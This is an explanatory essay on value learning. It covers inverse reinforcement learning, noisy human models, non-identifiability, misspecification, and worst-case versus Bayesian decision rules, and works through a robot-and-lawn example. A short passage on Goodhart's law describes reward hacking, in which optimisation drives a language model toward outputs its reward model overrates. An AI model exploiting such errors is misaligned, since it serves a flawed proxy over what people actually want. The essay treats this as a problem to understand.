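# Worst-case, Bayesian and satisficing approaches to uncertainty about the human in value learning

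## What a machine has to infer about a person

Value learning is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to have machines work out what people want from evidence, chiefly their behavior, so that a designer need not write the goal down in advance. A chess program needs only the rule that a win counts 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, but nobody knows how to write an equally short rule for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, two examples from Rawat and Rust's survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

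A machine that learns what a person wants from their behaviour has to assume something about how wants lead to actions, because people slip, forget and misjudge. If the assumption is wrong, the machine can infer the wrong wants even from accurate data. Researchers disagree about whether a machine that is unsure which assumption is right should average over the possibilities, prepare for the worst of them, or limit how hard it pursues any goal.

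### Reward functions, policies and human models

A reward function assigns each situation or action a number representing how good it is for the person. A policy determines what the agent does in each situation, possibly at random. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns a policy from a reward function by trying actions and shifting towards those that earn more reward over time. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function that would account for observed behaviour. The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced it in a 2000 paper. The largest published real-world use that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where a team fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

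Much work on IRL aims at imitation, which at best matches the person. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* describes a higher goal, a reward function that captures what people care about, so that a more capable system could serve them better than they serve themselves. To learn this function, the machine has to know which of the person's actions were mistakes, whereas a machine that only imitates can copy them too.

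That knowledge has to come from a human model, an assumption about how a person's reward function produces their behaviour, including their mistakes. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) calls this a behavioural model and finds that most current IRL algorithms use one of three. The first assumes that the person always acts optimally, the second that they act optimally with some noise, and the third that they weigh reward against a preference for keeping their behaviour as random as possible. The third roughly describes someone who avoids plans that a single error would ruin.

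### A robot, a load and a lawn

A robot has to carry a load past its owner's lawn. It can cross the grass, go around it, or stop and leave the load where it is. The owner either does not mind wheels on the lawn (A) or minds a great deal (B). Each column of the table is one possible reward function.

| Action | A: owner does not mind | B: owner minds a great deal |
|---|---|---|
| Cross | 10 | −10 |
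| Go round | 7 | 2 |
| Stop | 3 | 3 |

Regret is the difference between the best result the agent could have obtained had it known the truth and the result it did obtain. If A is true and the robot goes round, the owner gets 7 where 10 was possible, so the regret is 3.

Before any evidence comes in, the robot gives A and B a probability of one half each. These starting probabilities are the prior. The robot then observes one event: the owner walks across the lawn. The posterior is the set of probabilities that the hypotheses have once the robot has taken this into account, and Bayes' rule supplies it:

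P(A | crossed) = P(crossed | A) × P(A) ÷ [P(crossed | A) × P(A) + P(crossed | B) × P(B)]

The prior gives P(A) and P(B). A human model has to provide the other two terms, which are the chances that each kind of owner would cross.

Suppose the owner is attentive, and picks the better of crossing and going round nine times in ten. An owner who does not mind does better by crossing (10 against 7), and so crosses with probability 0.9. An owner who minds does better by going round (2 against −10), and crosses only by mistake, with probability 0.1. Then

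P(A | crossed) = (0.9 × 0.5) ÷ (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.45 ÷ 0.50 = 0.9

Now suppose the owner is absent-minded, and picks either way with probability one half whatever the stakes. Then

P(A | crossed) = (0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.25 ÷ 0.50 = 0.5

Both calculations use the same prior and the same observation, so the change from 0.5 to 0.9 comes entirely from assuming that the owner was paying attention. The crossing is no evidence for that assumption, because when A and B are equally likely, an attentive owner would cross half the time, as an inattentive one would.

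Both calculations also assume that the owner was choosing between crossing and going round. For most observed behaviour, the machine has to guess what the options were, and Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) warn in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that a wrong guess can spoil the inference. Their example, a grid with a rug on it, is similar to the lawn. When a person picks between two given paths that both end at the goal, the choice reveals something about the rug but nothing about the goal. Walking round the rug to the goal unprompted reveals something about both, because the alternatives then include paths that never reach the goal.

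With two hypotheses, applying Bayes' rule takes one line of arithmetic, but real environments are much harder. Chan and van der Schaar (2021) point out in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the classic method has to solve the whole planning problem again for every candidate reward function, thousands of times, so practical systems use approximate posteriors.

### The Boltzmann-rational formula

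The attentive owner errs one time in ten whether the error costs 3 points or 12. People are presumably more careful when more is at stake, and the standard noisy human model has this feature. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses better options more often, with a probability that rises exponentially with their value:

P(a) ∝ exp(b × value of a)

Dividing each of these weights by their sum over all the options turns them into probabilities. In a task with several steps, the value of an action includes the later reward that the person can expect from it.

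The number b measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At b = 0 every option is equally likely, as with the absent-minded owner. As b grows without limit, the probability that the person picks the best option approaches 1. With two options, only the gap between their values matters, and the odds in favour of the better one are exp(b × gap). For the lawn, where the gap is 3 under A and 12 under B, the owner crosses with the following probabilities.

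| b | Owner A crosses | Owner B crosses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 23% |
| 1 | 95% | about 1 in 163,000 |

No value of b reproduces the attentive owner's behavior. Setting b to about 0.73 gives nine-to-one odds under A, but it gives odds of 6,561 to one against crossing under B, so a single crossing would raise the posterior for A to 0.9998. The flat nine-in-ten rule keeps the arithmetic easy and allows for the owner making a serious mistake.

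Jeon and colleagues derive this formula as the least committal distribution (the one with the highest entropy) for a person who on average comes within some fixed distance of the best available reward. Economists derived the same exponential formula from different assumptions. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, people always choose the best option, but partly for reasons that the observer cannot see, and the formula follows if those hidden reasons have a particular bell-shaped distribution. The same pattern of choices could therefore come from someone who makes mistakes or from someone with private reasons. The difference hardly matters for predicting choices, but it matters a good deal for a machine meant to improve on them, which ought to correct mistakes and leave private reasons alone.

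The Boltzmann-rational formula is in everyday use. Developers who train a language model on human feedback show people two answers and ask which is better. They then fit a reward model, a network that predicts such judgements, on the assumption that the odds of preferring one answer rise exponentially with how far its reward exceeds the other's. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes this as the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, which is the Boltzmann-rational formula with two options. In robotics and related work, *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses the general version as its model of human feedback.

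Someone has to choose b, and they usually do so informally. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that earlier work either left b out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or fixed it by rule of thumb for every kind of feedback. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that most current Bayesian IRL methods still need the designer to supply it.

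### Three kinds of doubt

The least serious kind of uncertainty about a person comes from having seen too little of them. If the robot correctly assumes its owner is attentive and A is true, most new observations will be crossings. Each crossing multiplies the odds for A by nine, so they reach 9 to 1 after one, 81 to 1 after two, and 729 to 1 after three. An occasional walk round the lawn divides the odds by nine, but over time the doubt shrinks towards zero.

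Non-identifiability means that different hypotheses fit all possible behaviour equally well, so no data can separate them. The economist Charles Manski distinguishes this from a shortage of data by asking what an observer could conclude from complete knowledge of the process that generates the data. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (Manski, 2025) explains that the answer sets an upper bound on what an observer can learn from any finite sample. The bound is severe for the absent-minded owner. After a year of watching, the robot would know that crossings make up half the total, and hence that the owner is absent-minded, but it would still put the probability of A at 0.5.

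It is easier to infer the rewards of Boltzmann-rational people, but their behaviour still doesn't fully determine them. As *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, the behaviour depends on b and the reward function only through their product. An owner with b = 0.1 and the values in the lawn table behaves the same as an owner with b = 0.01 and values ten times as large. So a machine can't tell from behaviour alone whether someone is pursuing strong wishes carelessly or weak wishes carefully. This is a problem when the machine has to weigh a gain under one hypothesis against a loss under another, because the comparison depends on the size of the rewards.

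Adding the same amount to the reward of every option also leaves a Boltzmann-rational person's choices unchanged, which is why, as Liu and colleagues explain, comparisons between answers reveal only differences in reward. In tasks with several steps, even more reward functions fit the same behaviour. Rawat and Rust give the classic construction, which assigns an arbitrary number to each situation, adds that number (suitably discounted) to the agent's reward on arrival, and subtracts it on departure. These changes cancel along every route, so the person behaves the same way under the new reward function.

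The harm from this ambiguity depends on where the machine will act. Skalse and Abate proved that for the standard human models the ambiguity is harmless as long as the machine uses the learnt reward function in the environment where it learnt it. This guarantee doesn't extend to a new environment, where two reward functions that fit the person's behaviour equally well may favour different actions. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that observing the same agent in two environments that work differently enough determines the reward function up to a constant. These results assume a known human model. When the machine has to learn the human model from the same behaviour, the ambiguity is greater and impossibility theorems apply.

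A model is misspecified when the truth is not among the hypotheses it includes. Suppose the owner cares a great deal about the lawn but crosses it every morning out of habit, and regrets it every evening. The robot has only the attentive model, so it treats each crossing as nine-to-one evidence for A, and after ten crossings its odds for A are about 3.5 billion to one. The arithmetic is correct, and more data of the same kind make the error worse. The posterior doesn't reveal the problem, because it only divides belief among the hypotheses the designer included.

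Every human model in use is probably misspecified to some degree, and Skalse and Abate doubt that anyone will ever build a perfectly specified one. They note that people commonly depart from the standard models by discounting the future in a way that makes them inconsistent over time, and by caring about risk in ways that most IRL work ignores. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) adds that earlier attempts to model uncertain or error-prone people assumed that their policies were fixed, but a person may still be learning what they like.

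Ghosal and colleagues measured the harm caused by assuming a wrong value of b. They simulated people with different true values of b in small grid worlds, and compared a learner that assumed b = 1 with one that first estimated b from tasks whose reward function it already knew. When the simulated people were much noisier than b = 1 implies, the learner that assumed b = 1 had clearly higher regret. Overestimating b did more harm than underestimating it. The lawn example shows why. Suppose B is true and the owner crosses by mistake. A robot that assumes b = 0.1 gives that crossing a 23% chance under B and still considers B plausible, while one that assumes b = 1 gives it a chance of 1 in 163,000 and almost rules B out.

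This is why they advise guessing low when in doubt. The results of a study with seven volunteers were consistent with this advice. Estimating b helped when the volunteers had to steer through an interface that was deliberately hard to control, and made little difference when they only compared two paths. The sample is tiny, but the mechanism follows from the formula and does not depend on the study. Estimating b does not correct every kind of error, however. For simulated people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes, the estimated value did no better than the default, because optimism is a different kind of error from noise.

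### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, based on a 1975 remark by the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In value learning, the measure is the inferred reward function. The harder an agent optimises it, the more small errors in it can make the agent's behaviour diverge from what the person wants.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this amplification as a central difficulty for any agent with a slightly wrong goal. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a high score from a large language model's reward model goes with real quality early in training, but strong optimisation then pushes the language model towards kinds of output that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial features drive the score. The lawn robot has little room to exploit an error in this way because it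 has only three actions, whereas a language model chooses among an enormous number of possible answers, at least one of which the reward model probably overrates badly.

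## Four rules for choosing without knowing the truth

After watching its attentive owner cross the lawn, the robot assigns a probability of 0.9 to the owner not minding wheels on the grass. It still needs a rule for turning that belief into an action. Work on value learning mainly uses four such rules, all older than the field: maximising expected value, maximin, minimax regret and satisficing. They don't all lead to the same action in this case.

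In the formulas, V(a, h) is the value of action a if hypothesis h is true, and p(h) is the probability of h. In the lawn example, h is either A (the owner does not mind) or B (the owner minds a great deal).

### The rules and their origins

To maximise expected value, the robot weights each possible result by its probability and picks the action with the highest total:

choose a to maximise Σ p(h) × V(a, h)

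Crossing scores 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8, going round scores 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 2 = 6.5, and stopping scores 3, so the robot crosses. It would cross at any probability of A above 0.8, go round between 0.2 and 0.8, and stop below 0.2.

Daniel Bernoulli applied a version of this rule to gambles in the eighteenth century. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet certain consistency conditions ranks them by expected value on some scale, which economists call utility. Their proof covered only gambles with stated probabilities. In 1954 Leonard Savage removed that restriction by showing that a person whose choices satisfy his axioms behaves as though they had assigned a probability to every event and maximised expected utility. Defenders of the rule rely heavily on these theorems, because anyone who departs from it has to give up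 at least one of the axioms.

Maximin uses no probabilities. The robot looks up the worst value each action could have and picks the action whose worst value is highest:

choose a to maximise minₕ V(a, h)

The worst values are −10 for crossing, 2 for going round and 3 for stopping, so the robot stops. It would stop even at a posterior of 0.999, since B remains possible. The rule comes from the theory of zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The statistician Abraham Wald applied it to decisions made from data, treating the unknown truth as the opponent. Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, proved that worst-case solutions exist under weak conditions.

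Wald worked with losses, and in his simplest examples a correct decision costs 0 and a wrong one costs 1. A loss of that kind is already a regret. Savage treated regret as a quantity in its own right in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951), and the rule that resulted is minimax regret:

choose a to minimise maxₕ [V*(h) − V(a, h)]

Here V*(h) is the value of the best action if h is true. In the lawn example, V*(h) is 10 under A and 3 under B.

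| Action | Regret if A | Regret if B | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| Go round | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Stop | 7 | 0 | 7 |

Under the regret rule, the robot goes round, because the rule compares the four points that stopping loses when A is true with the one point it gains when B is true. Maximin prefers stopping because of the one-point gain and gives no weight to the four-point loss.

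Satisficing has a different ancestry. The economist Herbert Simon proposed it in the 1950s as a description of how people with limited time and information choose: they search until they find something good enough. With a required level s, the rule is

accept any a for which Σ p(h) × V(a, h) ≥ s

If the required score is 6 and the posterior is 0.9, the robot may cross (8) or go round (6.5) but may not stop (3). The rule doesn't determine which of the two acceptable actions it takes. If the designer raises the required score to 7, only crossing is acceptable, and at 9 no action is. Satisficing also needs another rule to supply the scores. A robot that scored actions by their worst value and required a 2 would accept going round or stopping. Satisficing is attractive for machines because it is less exposed to Goodhart's law than a search for the highest score. Quantilizers, which choose at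 random among the better actions, are also meant to reduce this exposure.

### Using evidence without a prior

Maximin and minimax regret, applied to the table, ignore the evidence that raised the robot's probability from 0.5 to 0.9. Wald's theory uses evidence without a prior by comparing plans, each of which specifies an action for every possible observation. The robot chooses a plan before it observes anything.

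Suppose the robot knows that its owner is attentive. It could plan to cross if the owner crosses and stop if the owner goes round. Under A, the owner goes round by mistake one time in ten and the robot stops, so the expected regret is 0.1 × 7 = 0.7. Under B, the owner crosses by mistake one time in ten and the robot crosses too, so the expected regret is 0.1 × 13 = 1.3. The plan's largest expected regret is therefore 1.3, compared with 3 for always going round, and no other plan without randomisation does as well. A robot that minimises its largest expected regret over plans will cross after seeing its owner cross, but one that waits until then and applies the same rule to the table alone will go round.

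Planning ahead doesn't improve the maximin result here, because always stopping guarantees 3 and every other plan has an expected value below 3 when B is true. The improvement for minimax regret also depends on the attentive model being right, because the one-in-ten error rate comes from that model.

### The least favourable prior

A theorem connects worst-case rules to expected value, even though worst-case rules use no probabilities. The lawn example is small enough to show how.

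With the bare table, the robot could also toss a weighted coin, crossing with probability x and otherwise going round. Its expected regret is 3(1 − x) if A is true and 1 + 12x if B is true. Raising x lowers the first figure and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. This happens at x = 2/15, where both are 2.6, compared with a worst case of 3 if the robot always goes round. The guarantee holds only on average over the coin toss. If B is true and the robot crosses the grass, its regret is still 13.

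Suppose a Bayesian robot tosses no coins and believes A with probability 0.8. Its expected regret is 0.2 × 13 = 2.6 from crossing, 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6 from going round, and 5.6 from stopping. Its lowest expected regret is therefore 2.6, the same number. With any other belief, the best action has a lower expected regret. At 0.5 the robot goes round and expects a regret of 2, and at 0.9 it crosses and expects 1.3. The belief 0.8 is called the least favourable prior because it makes the best action's expected regret as high as possible.

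A graph shows why the two numbers agree. Each action is a point, with its regret under A on the horizontal axis and its regret under B on the vertical axis. Crossing is at (0, 13), going round at (3, 1) and stopping at (7, 0). Choosing between two actions by tossing a weighted coin gives a point on the line between them. To prove that a minimax choice always exists when there are finitely many hypotheses, *Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory* grows a box from the origin until it touches the set of available points. In the lawn example, the box is a square whose corner touches the line between crossing and going round at (2.6, 2.6). That line falls 4 units for every unit it moves to the right, which matches the 4 to 1 odds on A in the least favourable prior.

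The general statement, for finitely many hypotheses and actions and with randomising allowed, is:

the smallest achievable value of the largest expected regret = the highest value, over all priors, of the lowest expected regret

Under any prior, a choice's expected regret is an average of its regrets under the separate hypotheses, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The right-hand side therefore cannot exceed the left. Von Neumann's minimax theorem for zero-sum games gives the reverse inequality.

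*Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) proves the result for agents that act over many steps and adapt to what they observe, given a finite set of possible environments and a fixed number of steps. These agents know the reward function but are unsure how the environment works, which is the reverse of the robot's position. The proof also applies to the robot because it only requires expected regret to be a weighted sum over the hypotheses and over the policies the agent mixes. For problems with infinitely many hypotheses, *On the Existence of Least Favorable Distributions* (Lehmann, 1952) shows that a least favourable prior still exists under conditions much weaker than Wald's, provided the number of possible decisions is finite.

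The same equality holds for value instead of regret, so maximin also has least favourable priors. In the lawn example, these are all the priors that give A a probability of 0.2 or less, including the one that gives B a probability of 1. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider this version unsatisfactory because, if the priors are unrestricted, the worst one may make every reward zero, and then the agent's choice makes no difference. They therefore use regret, and find in simulations that policies built for the worst-case prior are more robust than policies built for a uniform prior.

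For regret, the least favourable belief is the one that makes the choice hardest, which need not be the most pessimistic one about the owner. Suppose crossing would lose owner B 100 points instead of 10. The least favourable probability of A then rises from 0.8 to about 0.97. A robot that gave B much weight would easily choose to go round, with little regret, so the hardest belief to act on is now one that nearly rules B out. A Bayesian would object that this belief has changed with the stakes, without any new evidence about the owner. Someone who minimises the largest regret acts as if they held a belief that is set by the payoffs and may be far from anything the evidence supports.

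### Sets of probabilities

An agent can use several probabilities, which is a middle option between trusting one and using none. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are not. Knightian uncertainty now usually means uncertainty to which an agent assigns no single probability.

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that reasonable people treat known and unknown probabilities differently. Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*, gives a version of Ellsberg's best-known kind of example, using two urns of black and white balls. Half the balls in one urn are black, and the mix in the other is unknown. Most people prefer to draw from the known urn, whether the prize is for drawing black or for drawing white. No probabilities fit both choices, because together they imply that black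 and white each have a probability below one half in the unknown urn, and the two probabilities must add up to 1. Ellsberg also tried his urns on Savage, who made choices that violated his own axioms.

The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler gave such choices a precise rule in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989). The agent holds a set C of probability distributions, which philosophers call a credal set, and judges each action by its lowest expected value over the set:

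choose a to maximise min over p in C of Σ p(h) × V(a, h)

If C allows any chance of black from 0.3 to 0.7 in the unknown urn, a bet on either colour from that urn is worth 0.3 of the prize, while a bet on the known urn is worth 0.5.

Gilboa and Schmeidler, like Savage, derived their rule from conditions on preferences. The most distinctive condition is uncertainty aversion, under which someone indifferent between two actions likes a mixture of them at least as much as either. An even mixture of a bet on black and a bet on white gives exactly a one-half chance of winning whatever the urn contains, which should appeal to someone who dislikes not knowing the odds. They proved that if a person's preferences satisfy both uncertainty aversion and a weakened form of the classical independence condition, along with some standard requirements such as transitivity, the person must rank actions by their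 lowest expected utility over some set of distributions.

In the lawn example, the posterior for A is 0.9 if the owner is attentive and 0.5 if the owner is absent-minded, and the crossing gave no evidence about which. A robot that doesn't put a probability on the human model can use the whole range from 0.5 to 0.9 as its credal set. All three actions do worst at 0.5, where crossing is worth 0, going round 4.5 and stopping 3, so the robot goes round. The rule becomes expected value if the set contains only 0.9, in which case the robot crosses, and maximin if the set runs from 0 to 1, in which case it stops.

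The argument for this rule starts from the premise that evidence may not justify any single probability. Bayesians can reply that a single probability doesn't capture everything they believe. They may assign one half to both urns, but a few draws would change the probability for the unknown urn and not for the known one. Hill accepts that this answers the point about belief. But the difference doesn't affect what a Bayesian chooses in a single bet, and Ellsberg's subjects thought it should.

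Someone can accept sets of probabilities without accepting that each action should be judged by the worst probability in the set. Hill describes a unanimity rule, under which the agent prefers one action to another only if it is better under every distribution in the set. For the range from 0.5 to 0.9, going round is always better than stopping, but whether it is better than crossing depends on the distribution. The rule therefore eliminates stopping but doesn't decide between crossing and going round. A robot has to do something, so it needs a further principle for such cases. Maximin expected value is one candidate, but Ellsberg's account of his subjects doesn't clearly support it. He thought they acted as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates implied, without actually expecting the worst. People also aren't always averse to unknown odds. Hill notes that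 they tend to prefer the unknown urn when there are ten colours instead of two.

The step to the worst member also conflicts with Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that a preference between two actions should not depend on what they yield in cases where they yield the same. For example, a fair coin might decide which colour the agent bets on in the unknown urn. Before the toss, the chance of winning is one half whatever the mix of colours. After the toss, the agent holds a bet on one particular colour, values it at 0.3, and would swap it for a known chance of 0.4. The agent can foresee that it would make this swap whichever way the coin falls, and would do better not to look at the result. Hill calls arguments of this type the main battleground between Bayesians and their critics, and reports that some critics accept this conflict in order to have a theory in which the quality of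 evidence affects choices.

The agent's choices also depend on how wide the set is. An agent that admits every mix for the unknown urn ranks a bet on black from it below a bet on black from an urn with 1 black ball and 99 white ones, which seems far too cautious. A narrower set avoids this, but someone has to decide how narrow. Hill cites a theorem that, if two agents have the same utilities, one is more averse to uncertainty than the other exactly when its set contains the other's. The set therefore reflects both what the agent believes and how much uncertainty it will tolerate. A designer who gives the lawn robot the range from 0.5 to 0.9 may be expressing doubt about the owner or adding caution, and the robot would behave the same way in either case.

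### Soares's objections

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares rejects the rule outright in the essay *Knightian uncertainty* (2014). He argues, among other things, that the rule doesn't produce the caution that makes it attractive. In his Game of Drawers, an agent faces one of two boxes without knowing which, and must open either a drawer containing a gamble or one containing a sure gain.

| | Gamble | Sure gain |
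|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99%: lose $1,000; 1%: gain $99,300 (average gain $3) | $2 |
| Box 2 | 99%: lose $1,000; 1%: gain $99,500 (average gain $5) | $10 |

If the agent has Knightian uncertainty about the box, it values the gamble at $3 and the sure gain at $2, so it takes the gamble and loses $1,000 ninety-nine times in a hundred. A Bayesian who assigns Box 2 a probability above one in six takes the sure gain. The argument is the same if the dollars are replaced with units of utility. Soares is right that an agent following this rule guards against whatever uncertainty the designer has put into the set and gambles freely on everything else.

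Putting all uncertainty into the set doesn't solve the problem, because in any realistic situation the worst conceivable outcome of almost every action is a catastrophe. An agent that admitted every possibility could hardly choose between actions. Some line therefore has to separate uncertainty that gets worst-case treatment from uncertainty that gets ordinary probabilities, and Soares considers any such line arbitrary. He argues that all of the uncertainty is in the agent's head, and that treating part of it as though an adversary controlled it mistakes ignorance for a feature of the world. He imagines a finished tennis match between a strong player and a weak one, where the agent knows only that the right probability for either of them having won is 0 or 1. An agent that judges each bet by the worst of these possibilities refuses to back either player, even at odds of a billion to one.

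The tennis example is weaker than it looks, because the agent can choose the player by tossing a fair coin. It then has an even chance of winning the billion whoever won the match, so it accepts the bet under the rule. But if the agent applies the rule again after the coin lands, it will want to withdraw, which is the same problem as in the urn example.

In value learning, a designer could also draw the line less arbitrarily, by using sets of probabilities for doubts that come from non-identifiability and ordinary probabilities for doubts that further observation can settle. In infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning built on such sets, the line falls between the parts of the world that an agent can model and the parts it cannot. A Bayesian may answer that the robot must act under both kinds of doubt and can average over both, but would then be disagreeing about the rule rather than objecting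 that the line has no basis.

Soares's remaining argument is that caution belongs in the utilities rather than the decision rule. He compares a sure $100 with a bet on a thousand-sided die that pays $101 unless a 1 comes up, when he must pay $898. The bet is worth a tenth of a cent more on average, but he would refuse it because losing $898 would hurt more than the extra dollars would help. If the same figures were utilities, he would accept the bet, because they would already include the hurt, the regret and the dislike of risk, and a cautious decision rule would count these twice.

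This argument, unlike the other two, requires the agent to know the utilities. Soares concedes that people rarely do, since they deal in things like money, time and friendship, whose utilities aren't given. He allows that planning for the worst may be a useful rule of thumb for them. A machine that learns values is in a worse position, because the utilities are what it is trying to learn. Its designer cannot build the owner's caution into the −10 for crossing when neither of them knows whether −10 is right.

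The Bayesian approach treats the utilities as one more unknown and averages over them, but averaging requires a common scale. Multiplying everything in column B by ten makes crossing worth −100, going round 20 and stopping 30. The attentive owner's error rate does not depend on the stakes, so the posterior stays at 0.9. Going round now has the highest expected value (8.3, against −1 for crossing and 5.7 for stopping). The worst-case rules also compare numbers across the columns, so their choices change too: maximin switches from stopping to going round, and minimax regret from going round to stopping.

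## The Bayesian approach: averaging over what the person might want

On the lawn, the robot updated its beliefs with Bayes' rule and then chose the action with the highest expected value. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning applies the same two steps to environments with many situations, where there are far too many hypotheses to list in a table. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) introduced the method, and most later work keeps its aim but changes the computation.

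### From prior to policy

In the original method, a reward function is a list of numbers, one for each situation the person could be in, and the prior gives a probability to every such list. A designer who has no idea what the person wants can treat all values within some range as equally likely. If most situations probably don't matter to the person, a prior concentrated near zero fits better.

The likelihood comes from the Boltzmann-rational model with a fixed b. If the person's policy stays the same while the machine watches, the probabilities of the separate choices multiply:

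P(R | record) ∝ P(R) × P(choice 1 | R) × P(choice 2 | R) × …

To turn these scores into probabilities, the machine would have to add them up over every possible reward function, which is rarely feasible. But comparing two reward functions takes only the ratio of their scores, so Ramachandran and Amir use a random walk. The algorithm starts from an arbitrary reward function and repeatedly tries a small change to it. If the changed version scores higher, the algorithm adopts it. If it scores a third as high, the algorithm adopts it one time in three. Over a long run, the walk spends time at each reward function in proportion to its posterior probability, so its positions at each step serve as a sample from the posterior.

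The machine then needs a policy, and a theorem saves it a great deal of work. For any fixed policy, the total reward to expect is a weighted sum of the rewards of the situations, with weights that depend on how often and how soon the policy reaches each one. Averaging such sums over the posterior gives the same answer as averaging the rewards first. The policy that does best on average is therefore the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward function, and the machine has to plan only once. This policy also has the lowest expected regret, added up over starting situations. (Ramachandran and Amir state the theorem for other ways of combining regrets too, including taking the largest, but their proof covers only the sum.)

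If the posterior probability of A is 0.9, crossing the lawn has a 90% chance of a reward of 10 and a 10% chance of −10, for a mean of 8. Planning with the mean treats this the same as a guaranteed 8. Risk-averse methods use more of the posterior than its mean.

Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that maximising expected return may not be enough where errors are serious. They look for a policy whose regret stays within a chosen margin with a chosen probability. Under the same posterior, the lawn robot's regret is certain to stay within 3 if it goes round, but has only a 90% chance of doing so if it crosses. A designer who demands 95% would rule out crossing until the robot had seen more of its owner's behaviour. Bajgar and colleagues' algorithm speeds up this learning by starting new demonstrations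 where they should reveal most about the policy's remaining errors, though so far they have tested it only in small gridworlds.

### Including the human model in the posterior

Ramachandran and Amir take b as given, though they concede in a footnote that the probabilities should depend on it. In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) give b its own prior and sample b and the reward function together. This produces a joint posterior, which assigns a probability to each combination of reward function and human model.

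They tested this on random environments and random mazes, with simulated demonstrators of varying reliability. The learnt policies scored higher than the demonstrators on the demonstrators' own reward functions. This is possible because the algorithm treats some of the demonstrator's actions as mistakes and doesn't repeat them.

In the lawn example, the human model describes either an attentive owner or an absent-minded one. Let w be the robot's prior probability that the owner is attentive, which is the same whatever the owner thinks about the grass. After one crossing, the joint posterior is as follows.

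| | A: does not mind | B: minds a great deal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 0.9w | 0.1w | w |
| Absent-minded | 0.5(1 − w) | 0.5(1 − w) | 1 − w |

Adding up the column for A gives

P(A) = 0.9w + 0.5(1 − w) = 0.5 + 0.4w

The robot crosses only when P(A) is above 0.8, which requires w to be above 0.75. The last column shows that the crossing did not change w, so at this stage the robot's action depends on the value of w that the designer supplied.

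A second observation does affect w. An attentive owner tends to do the same thing each time, so two crossings in a row have a probability of 0.41 if the owner is attentive and 0.25 if not. If w started at 0.5, it rises to 0.62, and P(A) rises from 0.7 after the first crossing to 0.803 after the second, just enough for the robot to cross. If the owner crosses once and goes round once, w falls to 0.26 and P(A) returns to 0.5. The robot can learn about attention because the two models predict different patterns of behaviour. If two combinations of human model and reward function always predict the same behaviour, observing the owner can't change their relative probabilities from those in the prior.

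*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) models a demonstrator who may notice some features of a task and overlook others, rather than one who is simply attentive or inattentive. The robot collects one set of demonstrations without guidance and a second after directing the person's attention to features that the first set left unclear. The method assumes that the same reward function underlies both sets but gives each set its own reliability values. By the same reasoning, a crossing that the owner makes just after a reminder about the grass should count for more than one made on an ordinary morning.

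### How far the computation scales

Besides the computation that repeated planning requires, Chan and van der Schaar gave two reasons why the random walk fails on realistic problems. It builds reward functions from features a designer has chosen by hand, and it needs a finite list of situations. Their alternative trains two neural networks side by side. One outputs a mean and a variance for the reward in each situation, and the other a single estimate of the value of each action. This is much faster, but its uncertainty estimates are unreliable.

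*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compared its method, QVIRL, with Chan and van der Schaar's older one on 100 random 8-by-8 gridworlds, with five demonstrations of five steps each. A 90% interval for the reward should contain the true reward in about 90% of the squares. Chan and van der Schaar's intervals did so in 52%, and QVIRL's in 90%. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best possible policy 100, planning for the posterior mean scored 71 with QVIRL and −22 with the older method. A slow sampling method, used as the reference, scored 75.

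QVIRL learns a distribution over the values of actions and derives the rewards from it. This takes little computation, because the reward for an action is its value minus the discounted value of the best action available afterwards. Avoiding repeated planning let QVIRL learn two Atari games from raw screen images and 20 demonstrations each. It averaged 19.7 points in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, close to the 20.0 and 740 of a leading imitation method that provides no posterior.

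In both the gridworlds and the Atari games, the demonstrators were programs that followed the Boltzmann-rational formula, so the human model was correct by construction. The accurate intervals are evidence that the inference works, but not that the formula describes people well.

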